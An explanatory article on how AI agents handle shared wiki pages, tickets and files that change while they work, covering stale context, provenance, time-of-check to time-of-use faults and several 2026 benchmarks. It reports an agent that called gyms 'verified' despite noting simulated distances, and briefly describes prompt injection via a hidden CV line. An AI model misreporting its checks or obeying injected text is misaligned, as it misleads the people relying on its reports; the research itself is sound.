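# How AI agents reason over shared records that others can edit, and how they can know where the text came from

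## What is an editable shared record, and how does an agent come to hold an old copy of it?

A shared record is a wiki page, ticket, comment thread, document or file that several people or programs can edit. Most office work depends on such records. People look up the refund policy on a wiki page, a bug report in a ticket or last week's decision in a chat thread, then act on what they find. AI agents now do this too. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another, and it often chooses to fetch a record and read it. The agent receives a copy, which stays the same even if other people edit the record while the agent works.

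### How the text reaches the model

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a wiki page by itself. A developer gives it tools, which are operations that ordinary software carries out at the model's request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the usual sequence. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. If the model needs a page, it replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as the page's title. The application runs the tool and sends the output back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run this loop. In either case the model receives only the tool's description and the text the tool returned, and it has no standing connection to the wiki.

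Each time the application calls the model, it sends the whole conversation again, including the results of earlier tool calls. A page the agent fetched at step 5 is therefore still in the model's input at step 12. Unless the tool timestamped it, the page looks no different from one fetched a moment ago.

The context window holds all this. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, and compares it to working memory. It includes tool results, and by default it keeps earlier turns in full. Anthropic's larger models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so an agent can work for a long time before any text has to be removed, and old copies of a record stay in the window longer.

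The text that a tool returned and that now sits in the context is an observation. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a precise account of when an observation has gone bad. Let R be a record, and let oᵢ be the text that came back when the agent read R at step i. Let Cⱼ be the agent's context just before a later step j. Then:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

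An observation is stale if it is still in the context and a fresh reading of the same record would return something else. Its age doesn't matter, since a copy made two seconds ago may already be stale and an hour-old copy of a page that nobody has edited is still fine.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a small online shop where an agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because the old figure is still in its context. Another agent or a database transaction could also have made the edit. They note that existing agent software does little to notify the model of such changes, and in their experiments, models left with the old text often answered from it.

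Agents normally reuse text they fetched earlier. In *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents that share state, only 26.1% of the pieces of shared state that influenced an agent's reasoning at a given step had been fetched in that same step. The paper also estimates that an agent's copy could be up to 15 steps old, or roughly 81 seconds at about 5.4 seconds per step. It calls this a worst case, but 5.4 seconds is an average, so a session with slow steps could exceed it.

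Applications also trim long conversations, and Anthropic describes several ways to do this. "Clearing" removes old tool results that the agent could fetch again, and keeps only a note that the call took place. This helps with staleness, since an agent that needs the text must fetch it again. "Compaction" replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and agents can also write notes to outside storage for later sessions. These methods may make staleness worse, because a figure can remain in a summary or note long after the page it came from has left the context, with nothing linking it to that page. The repair system that Liu and colleagues built tracks observations, but does not update any summaries, plans or decisions that the model derived from them.

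### Kinds of record, and what they keep of their past

It is easier to tell whether a record has changed if it has a history of revisions. A revision is a saved state of the record, usually with its own identifier, time and editor. Products differ widely in whether they keep old revisions and in who may view or delete them.

Wikis generally keep a detailed edit history. Wikipedia's *Help:Page history* describes a list of every past change to a page, with its date and time, the editor's username or IP address, and the editor's summary of the edit. Programs can also request a revision's ID, timestamp and user from MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. Company wikis, where staff with editing rights can change a page, are a little less exact. Atlassian's Confluence also creates a new version whenever someone modifies a page, but several people may contribute to one version. According to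 Atlassian's *Page History and Page Comparison Views*, a reader can then see their names but not which of them changed what. Atlassian's *Re‑introduce visible numeric version labels* is a request to put version numbers back into the history panel of the cloud product, where people can no longer see them, although programs can still retrieve them. If an agent correctly reported that it had read version 37, a colleague checking this in the history panel would have to count the versions to find it.

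A ticket is a task or fault report, with fields such as status and assignee and a series of comments underneath. The comments often contain the real instructions, but changes to them can be the least well recorded. In Jira Cloud, Atlassian's ticket system, the history tab shows changes to fields but not edits or deletions of comments, according to Atlassian's open feature request *Ability to track comment edits and deletions in Jira Cloud*. GitHub, the code-hosting site, calls its tickets issues and keeps a history of comment edits. According to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*, anyone who can read a repository can see this history. The comment's author and anyone with write access to the repository can delete the content of a past edit, but the editor's name and the time of the edit remain.

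Chat threads control changes even more loosely. By default, any member of a Slack workspace can edit or delete their own messages, as Slack's *Edit or delete messages* explains, and owners and administrators can delete other people's. Owners of paid workspaces can choose whether Slack keeps a record of edits and deletions. By default it doesn't, according to *Manage data retention*, training material from Slack's parent company, Salesforce. Unless someone has changed that setting, an agent that returns to a thread may find different words there and no trace of the old ones.

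Shared documents have a version history, but an agent may not be able to see it. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, people without permission to edit a file cannot see its version history. Many organisations would sensibly let an agent view files but not edit them, and such an agent can read the text but not find out who last changed it. Google may also merge revisions, and a file's owner can permanently delete every unnamed version.

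Code repositories track versions strictly. Most use Git, a version-control program in which developers with access change files and then "commit" the changes. Each commit stores a snapshot, a fixed copy of all the project's files at one moment. Git also names everything it stores by a content hash, a short value computed from a text that in practice changes whenever the text changes. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, states that any change to a message will very probably produce a different value. One of its algorithms, SHA-256, turns a text of practically any length into 256 bits, so two long documents can be compared by comparing two short strings. Committed work is hard to lose, but an agent often reads files with uncommitted changes, and Git has no revision for those versions. A content hash can still identify them, and Liu and colleagues use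 one as the version of each file.

### Agents at work inside the records

Until recently, an assistant mostly saw what a user pasted into it. Agents now work inside the record itself. In October 2025, Linear, which makes ticket software, announced in *GitHub Copilot agent* that users could delegate a ticket to GitHub's coding agent or mention it in a comment. The agent takes in the full context of the ticket and starts a draft code change, and people steer it by commenting on the draft. In March 2026, GitHub began to show agents' sessions on the ticket, below the names of the people and agents assigned to it, each with a live status such as "working" or "waiting for review". A session waiting for review can hold its copy of the text until the reviewer responds, which may take much longer than 81 seconds.

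Version history pages are also starting to use agents. In February 2026, a member of the Confluence team reassured users on Atlassian Community that an AI summary of the changes between two versions supplemented the highlighted differences rather than replacing them.

In the Linear arrangement, a comment on the draft is part of the shared record and also a way for people to give the agent instructions. The agent therefore has to treat some of the text it reads as information and some as instruction, even though both come through the same channel.

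### Current, by whom, and approved?

Someone who wants to rely on a record can ask whether the text is current, who wrote it, and whether it is the text that was approved. These are separate questions, and a good answer to one provides very little information about the others, although people tend to group all three under a word like "trustworthy".

Checking currency means comparing the agent's copy with the record as it now stands. Checking authorship means examining the text's provenance, its documented origin: who or what produced it, when, from which sources and through which changes. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), the introduction to a family of web standards on provenance, describes provenance as a basis for judging the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of the thing produced. Checking approval means comparing the text the agent is about to act on with the text a responsible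 person looked at when they approved it.

It also matters why a record changed. Nearly all edits are honest. A price goes up, someone fixes a typo, or a manager changes her mind. A few edits are made to mislead whoever reads the record next. The two kinds look alike in a page history, which shows the edits but not the motives behind them. Rereading the page is the natural fix after an honest edit, but after a dishonest one it just gives the agent the altered text.

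Some alterations target the model that reads the record. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system. Current language models enforce no boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. An altered record can also mislead a model without containing an instruction. If someone puts a wrong number in a policy, a filter that looks for hidden commands has none to detect.

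### An invented example: the refund at 10:05

Suppose a company keeps its refund policy on a wiki page. Revision 41 allows the support agent to refund up to $200 without asking anyone. The agent reads the page at 10:00. At 10:02 the finance manager saves revision 42, which lowers the limit to $100. At 10:05 the agent refunds a customer $150.

The agent's observation went stale at 10:02, and the refund broke the rule in force when the agent paid it. Comparing revision numbers just before the payment would have caught this. A stale copy does not always lead to a wrong act, however. If the customer had been owed $80, the observation would have been just as stale, but the refund would have been correct under both revisions. A new revision number also does not always mean new text. If the finance manager had restored the old text exactly at 10:04, as revision 43, the revision number would have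 differed from the agent's 41, but the content hash would have matched. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the agent's copy would then no longer have been stale.

The same clock times can also illustrate a problem with authorship. Suppose the limit had been $100 all year, and at 9:58 someone who stood to gain from a larger refund raised it to $200 in revision 41. The finance manager then restored the $100 limit in revision 42. At 10:00 the agent held a current copy of a false policy, and a freshness check at 10:01 would have passed. The editor's name might have raised a doubt if the tool had returned it with the text. Suppose instead that $200 was the correct limit and someone dishonestly raised it to $2,000 in revision 42. The old copy would then have protected the company, and an agent that reread the page at 10:04 would have picked up the false limit.

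In the honest version of the example, suppose a support manager read revision 41 at 9:55 and told the agent to settle the morning's claims under it. If the agent keeps to revision 41, it follows the text she approved but breaks the current rule. If it rereads the page and follows revision 42, it obeys a current rule that the right person wrote but she has never seen. A content hash taken at 9:55 would show that the text had changed since she read it. It would not show whether she had approved that exact text or whatever the company's policy was at the time of payment. Security engineers call the general fault, in which something changes between a check and the act that relies on it, time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU).

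## Do agents notice when something they have read has changed?

In the refund example, the agent could not know about revision 42 unless it read the page again or other software notified it. Experiments therefore mostly test what an agent does when it gets some evidence of a change, such as a warning, a newer document or a remark that contradicts the old text. The agent often carries on as before. Agents do much better when software replaces the old text before the model sees it again.

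Liu and colleagues extend their definition of a stale observation to the whole context. The context Cⱼ before step j is volatile if it holds at least one stale observation:

volatile(Cⱼ) ⇔ there is an oᵢ in Cⱼ such that stale(oᵢ, j)

A volatile context causes a failure only when the agent treats the old text as still accurate and produces something that conflicts with the current record. In the free-shipping example, the context became volatile when someone lowered the threshold, and the failure occurred when the agent answered using the old figure.

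Some researchers use "stale" more loosely. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), which studies removing old tool results from the context, a stale observation is any result older than a set number of turns, whether or not its source has changed.

### How Concord repairs an old copy

Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord that sits between an agent's software and the records the agent reads. When a tool result enters the context, Concord gives the text an identifier and notes its source, the version and the part of the source that the agent read. It keeps an index from each text to its source and from each source to every text that came from it. It needs both directions because notice of a change comes from the source, but the repair has to be made in the context, and several agents may hold copies.

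When a source changes, Concord looks up the copies and tests whether the edit overlaps the part each agent read. If an agent read lines 20 to 40 of a file and someone rewrites line 300, the agent's copy is still up to date. Without this test, a long, frequently edited page would cause constant false alarms.

If the edit overlaps, Concord follows the policy the developer chose. It can refresh the old text, attach a warning to it, leave it out of later prompts, or make the agent read the source again before continuing. The version that Liu and colleagues tested patched the old text in place after a small edit, and after a larger one dropped it and required the agent to read the file again. An edit counted as small if the passage kept the same number of tokens and no more than a fifth of them changed (or no more than two, in a short passage). It also counted as small if the old and new versions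 scored at least 0.78 on a measure of similarity.

This rule measures how much of the text changed, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Cutting a refund limit from $200 to $100 changes only one number, so Concord would replace it without notifying the model. That is usually fine, but suppose the agent had already written in its plan that a $150 refund was within the limit. Concord does not revise conclusions drawn from old text, so the model would have a page giving a limit of $100 and a plan based on a limit of $200, with no sign that the page had changed. Liu and colleagues leave this harder problem to future work. Concord also deals only with what agents have read, and conflicts between several writers need other methods.

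### Forty questions and a file that changes

To test Concord, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and changed a name, date or number in one or more of the sentences that the answer depended on, making them false but plausible. As soon as the agent had read a false sentence, the test software restored the true one. The agent could do nothing except search the files, read them and submit an answer. Only the original answer counted as correct, so the agent had to stop relying on the false sentence it had just read.

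Each model worked under four conditions. In the first, it had no help. In the second, the software added a line saying which file had been modified. In the third, the agent had a diff tool that showed the false sentence next to the restored one, and the software rejected any answer until the agent had looked at the latest comparison. In the fourth, Concord repaired the context. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

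| | No help | Alert | Diff tool | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |
| Tokens used, all three models | 1.56 million | 1.66 million | 2.65 million | 1.42 million |

All three models answered every question correctly when nobody tampered with the files, so difficult questions do not explain the errors. Alerts added little overhead and removed about a third of the errors. The diff tool removed most of the rest, but agents took many more steps with it, and the GLM agents called it at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks. Over the three models combined, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff tool and about 9% fewer than agents used without help. The diff tool still left 15 wrong answers out of 120, even though those agents had seen the false and true sentences side by side.

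Liu and colleagues then examined the GLM runs to see why alerts fail. When GLM reopened a file after an alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it saw an alert and did not reread, it was right in 2 of 8. In the other 14 cases, the alert came only as GLM was trying to submit its answer. It did not reread the file in those cases either, and it was right in 4. The alert named the file but did not include the new text, which an agent could see only by rereading. In the runs without help, many of GLM's wrong answers repeated the false name or number. GLM chose when to reread, and it may have done so more often on easier questions, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

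Concord got its perfect score on 40 tasks, with local files and an artificial sequence of edits, and Liu and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere. The prototype detects only changes made through one file-editing tool. People edit a company wiki from their browsers, so Concord would need the wiki to report each change, or would have to check it repeatedly and might miss edits that came in quick succession. Every edit in the test replaced a false statement with a true one. If an attacker had done the reverse, Concord would have put the false statement into the agent's context just as reliably.

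### Evidence that agents have and don't use

Other researchers have also found that agents often fail to act on evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs. In 68 of them, or 72%, an observation or message had contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to signs of trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. The study looked only at failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such mistakes in time.

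Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied agents that came across a ready-made solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on another benchmark, AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents fetch the information they expect and rarely revise their strategy when they find something unexpected. However, an agent might reasonably treat using such a command as cheating, so this is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears.

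*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers took successful HotpotQA runs, replaced one important tool result with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with working tools. Across 3,175 runs on three models, agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, compared with roughly half for agents without help in the Concord test. Some of the difference is probably because the agent had already solved each of these tasks once. The agents also kept making tool calls, which could turn up the truth, whereas GLM in the Concord test often settled on an answer straight after reading the false sentence.

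However, 54.8% recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. An auditor of such a run would find a false statement in the log, then a correct answer, with no explanation of why the agent had dropped the statement. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results, but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read fluently. An out-of-date policy page also reads fluently, because it was a good page when someone wrote it.

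### When the news is indirect

An agent may also have to infer a change from text that doesn't mention what changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long chat histories between a user and an assistant. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer this.

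The benchmark contains 400 such conflicts, each in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens. Some involve a single fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities at a new flat in Portland. Others require the model to reason from one fact to another, as with the leg and the bicycle. Chao and colleagues gave the model three queries about each conflict, 1,200 in all. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as for a commute plan, that the model can answer well only by using the new information.

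The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the queries correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. On single-fact conflicts, Gemini was right 92% of the time when asked directly, 71% on ordinary requests and only 30% when the request relied on the old fact. People often make requests like this at work. For example, someone who writes a ticket telling an agent to "apply the $200 limit to these claims" assumes that the limit is still $200.

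Software that manages an agent's memory did not solve the problem. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. On requests that assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the model still failed in 99% of those cases. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in memory, and the model had to work out which was current each time a question came up.

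The researchers' prototype, CUPMEM, decides which old entries to retire when new information arrives. Using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains were large on direct questions and on requests that assumed the old fact. But on ordinary requests it scored 32% for single-fact conflicts and 43% for the others, still worse than Gemini did with no memory system.

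STALE is about people's lives, so its scores don't carry over directly to edited wiki pages. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark takes this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday.

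Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, ran a more tightly controlled test on four small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a current value from an authoritative source and a stored note with an old value. The largest model never followed a plain old note, but it began to do so as the researchers made the note look more recent, and it followed the most extreme version every time. Dating the note just one day later than the current entry sharply increased how often the model followed it. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them, so a timestamp is a useful clue only if it is accurate. Adding information about the notes, such as their dates and sources, improved accuracy in all four models, but only enough to fix the problem in the larger ones. When software settled the conflict before the model saw the prompt, all four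 were almost always right. The Concord and CUPMEM results are consistent with this.

### Acting on a claim without checking it

In these memory tests, the newer evidence was already in the prompt or in the agent's memory, but an agent at work often has to find it. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents do so. Each case gives an agent an ordinary technical task, a misleading claim relevant to the task, and a way to find out the truth. In one scenario, the agent has to choose the ledger for a billing job. The job request, the register of ledgers and the policy all point to the current ledger, but another document contains the misleading claim that the job still uses an old archive. The agent fails if it acts on the claim without checking it against the current evidence and records the archive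 as its choice.

The researchers turned 11 scenarios into 55 cases and ran each case five times on 14 combinations of a model and an agent program. Agents did the wrong thing in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst, failing in 96.4% of its runs. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, failing in 55.3%. It never failed on the scenario about approving a database migration but failed every time on the one about the billing ledger.

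Sheng and colleagues traced one of the migration cases to see what Claude had done right. Claude found a downloaded file that was presented as an up-to-date handoff and included a call to go ahead with the migration. It read the file, worked out what the migration would change, and looked up the records that actually governed the decision. It then left the migration unapplied.

Sheng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and used each round's results to guide the cases they generated for the next, so the 83.3% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in real use. Because the figure also combines stale claims with wrong and malicious ones, it cannot show how many failures come from staleness alone.

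Their review of the source code of four open-source agent programs, Gemini CLI, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode, is easier to apply to everyday use. All four can stop an agent from taking a risky action without permission, but none keeps a general record of how fresh the agent's information is. The safeguards therefore take effect after the agent has decided what to do. Someone approving a refund may see the amount and the customer's name but not know that the agent is relying on this morning's version of the policy.

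### Change notices in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can respond to a change only if it learns about the change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million a month. In MCP, a server is the program that offers the data, and a client is the part of the AI application that connects to the server.

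The current version of the standard, dated 28 July 2026, lets a client request notices when records change. The client opens a long-lived connection and lists the records to watch, and the server confirms which kinds of notice it will send, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026). When one of the records changes, the server sends a notice with that record's address. The notice doesn't include the new text, a revision number or the editor's name, so the client has to fetch the record again to find out what changed. Servers don't have to offer this feature, according to Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026).

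A client can also miss a notice while it is disconnected. The July version removed a mechanism for resending messages after a connection breaks (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers, servers do not save notices for disconnected clients. A client that reconnects should fetch everything it relies on again.

The notices also cover only what MCP calls resources, which are data that a server publishes at a fixed address. Agents often read a page by calling a tool instead, and the standard has no notice for tool results that have gone out of date. A server could offer the same wiki page both ways, but the client would then have to work out that the resource and the tool result were the same page.

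The July version also requires servers to specify how long a client may reuse its copy of a resource. This is only a hint, and someone may still edit the page during that time. If the refund page the agent read at 10:00 had come with a five-minute reuse time, the agent's copy would still have looked fresh at 10:04, two minutes after the finance manager lowered the limit.

There is little published evidence on whether clients use these notices. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026), from a company that sells gateway software for MCP, covered 22 clients and developer kits in the summer. Only two had adopted the July version, and both were tools for developers. Support has grown since then. *MCP Clients*, a survey by the community site modelcontextprotocol.info, found that Claude Code used the new version when connected to a test server on 26 October. It also found that the makers of Claude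 Code, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI all document support for resources, but it did not cover subscriptions to changes in a record. The official list, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, tracks 14 features, but subscriptions are not among them.

discord-mcp's *Client capability matrix* (2026) does cover subscriptions, under an earlier version of the standard. It lists Claude Desktop and Claude Code as supporting them and Cursor as not, but gives no sources for this.

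Clients have had trouble even with a simpler kind of notice, which reports that a server's list of tools or resources has changed. Anthropic documents support for it in Claude Code, but a user in the Cursor forum thread *MCP* found that both Cursor and Claude Code ignored a mid-session notice about new tools. According to Zuplo, Cursor's staff call this a known limitation of their product.

When a client receives a notice about a record, the standard leaves it to the client's developers to decide what to do with it. They could pass the notice to the model as a line of text, much like the alert in the Concord test, with which GLM answered 23 of 40 questions correctly. Or the client could fetch the new text and replace the old copy itself. Liu and colleagues suggest subscriptions of this kind as one way for Concord to learn about changes to remote records.

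## What goes wrong when a record changes between the check and the action?

Even a client that handles change notices well may act before a notice arrives. The agent then makes the same mistake as in the refund example. Programmers have known about this fault, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), for decades. They have two good remedies for it, but both are harder to apply to an agent.

### The fault in file systems

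*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces this fault to two security projects of the 1970s. Its standard example is a Unix program that runs with full administrator rights but saves data for an ordinary user. The program should write only to files the user is allowed to change, so it checks the user's permission for a file name and then opens the file with that name. If someone makes the name refer to a different file in between, the program opens a file whose permissions it never checked, which could be the system's password file.

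The weak point is the path name. Unix looks it up folder by folder each time a program uses it, so anyone who can alter one of those folders can change where the name leads. Unix also gives a program a number, called a file descriptor, when it opens a file. The descriptor points directly at that file, so other programs cannot redirect it.

Bishop and Dilger set out two conditions for an exploitable fault. One operation must rely on what an earlier one established, and someone untrusted must be able to change that in the interval between them. They built a tool that looks for such intervals in a program's code and ran it on sendmail, a mail program. It reported 24 possible intervals, and a person confirmed 5 of them. One could let an attacker read other users' confidential files. The next version of sendmail fixed this, on systems that allowed it, by changing a file's permissions through its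 descriptor instead of its name.

That fix is an example of the first classic remedy, binding to a stable object. The other is to combine the check and the use in one operation, so that nothing can happen between them. For instance, Unix has a single operation that checks whether a file name is taken and creates the file if it isn't.

A wiki page's title works much like a path name, since someone can rename the page and put another one under the old title. Fetching the page by its permanent ID avoids this. But Bishop and Dilger point out that the object can change as well as the link from its name, and that a program that reads a file is exposed to both. Most wiki edits change the object. In the refund example, the agent had the right page, but the finance manager changed what it said. Binding to revision 41 would have kept the text the same, but the agent would have been following an expired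 rule. When an action has to follow the current rule, the useful remedy is the joined operation, which pays $150 only if the limit is at least $150 at that moment.

### Why an agent's gap lasts seconds

Two neighbouring operations in an ordinary program are often only milliseconds apart, but an agent has to wait for the model between looking and acting. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed a Claude Opus 4.6 agent on ten desktop tasks. The gap between the screenshot and the click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

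The gap between the check and the action is longer when an agent acts on something it read several steps earlier than when it checks and acts within one step. Someone else can nearly always change a shared record during that gap, because people set up shared records so that others can edit them.

### Most office tasks have the fault's shape

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is an early study of the fault in agents that call tools. Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts, each with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it. They excluded tasks designed to test prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two calls, since a check followed by a use takes at least two. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. Working by hand from the reference lists, they labelled a task vulnerable if one call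 read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks (85%) vulnerable.

Nobody changed any records while the agent worked. The label means a change at the wrong moment could have made the action wrong, though the consequences would often have been mild. In one task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The high figure is not very surprising, since much office work is looking something up and then acting on it.

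Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. In the first, a model rewrote the user's request before the agent planned its work. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it became a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This barely helped, reducing the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, although no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the tasks were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan. The agent's tools probably limited the benefit too, because a request to check and act in one step is of little use to an agent whose tools can only do one or the other.

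The second defence was automatic detection. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled each pair in which the first tool could serve as a check and the second as a use. A monitor then compared the agent's calls with these pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it used the reference lists and 14% when it used the agent's actual plans. The descriptions show what a tool does, but they leave out what the user wants and how one call depends on another, both of which the researchers had considered when labelling by hand.

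The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a vulnerable pair of calls with a single tool that does both without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that the agent carried out) containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% measures something different from the 85% of tasks that the researchers had labelled vulnerable, because those labels were assigned by hand to the reference lists. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how they counted the 12%, but it would fit a count of what the automatic monitor caught. The monitor found 14% of the vulnerable plans, which is about 8 of the 66 tasks, or 12%. If the 12% was counted this way, both 12% and 8% leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement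 amounts to about three tasks.

### What a fused tool has to contain

The gap of 0.07 seconds also understates how old the agent's information was. In the log of the coffee-mug task, which Lilienthal and Hong print in an appendix, the agent listed the channels, read the messages in them, found Alice's question and wrote its reply. The monitor then recognised a vulnerable pair and swapped in a fused tool, which listed the channels again and sent the finished message. The model had already decided where to reply and what to write, so the new list could not affect either. The messages that the reply depended on were most of a second old, even though the two halves of the fused tool may have been only 0.07 seconds apart.

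Combining the check and the action in one call therefore protects the user only if the action depends on the result of the check. A refund tool meets this condition if it reads the current limit and pays only when the amount is within it. If it reads the limit but pays whatever amount the model had already decided on, the gap between reading and paying is very short, but nothing checks the amount against the limit.

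### Moved buttons and changed prices

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied browser agents, for which the fault can occur within a single step, between looking at a page and clicking on it. Their opening example is the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load over the spot the agent meant to click. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and s₂ its state when the action lands. Let Bind(a, s) be the page element or value that an action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when:

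s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The second half excludes most changes. For example, a new comment at the bottom of a shop's page changes the page but not the "buy" button.

Jiang and colleagues divide the changes that matter into layout changes, data changes, and expirations. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine pages they built and five tasks on real websites. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

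| Kind of change | Example | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the button | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Three agents, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed every layout case. They act on elements in the page's code, whereas the agents that failed click at screen coordinates. A coordinate is like a path name, because the click lands on whatever is there when it arrives. A reference to an element is more like a file descriptor. If the button moves, the click still reaches it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The agent has to use the element reference for the click itself. Another agent, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks by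 coordinates, and it failed the layout cases.

Binding an action to an element does not protect against a change in price. In one case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is planning. The button is the same element in the same place, and pressing it still buys a ticket, but the purchase no longer meets the user's condition. The formula covers this case only if the price counts as part of what the action refers to. With most changes to shared records, the action likewise still works, but the fact that justified it has changed. In the refund example, the payment tool worked as before, and only the limit was different.

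In one of the real cases, agents had to enter a value in a Google Sheets cell while other people were editing the sheet. All ten agents failed by entering something that conflicted with another update. Some of the other failures are less worrying. An agent fails the Yahoo Finance case if it reports a share price that has since moved, which happens to people too. A site rejects an expired password, although an agent that keeps retrying may never get in. The purpose-built pages changed on fixed schedules designed to expose the fault, so the results do not measure how often it happens in ordinary browsing.

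### Looking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose pre-execution validation as a defence. While the model plans, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout, ignoring cosmetic ones such as a new background colour. Just before the action, the software checks whether any changes were recorded. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

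They tested this on OpenAI's sample browser agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The fault occurred in all 14 cases without validation and in none with it. Each check added less than 0.05 seconds, while the model's reasoning typically took 5 to 15 seconds. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, because the agent still chose its action from an old view of the page.

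This is a strong result against the changes Jiang and colleagues tested, but they did not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. They acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshing advertisements, can set it off and cause needless pauses. All 14 cases involved a change that mattered, so software that refused every action would have scored just as well. The score also counts only faults avoided, not tasks finished. For example, if validation stops an agent from submitting an expired password, the agent still has not logged in. If share prices on a page update every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to think might never get permission to act.

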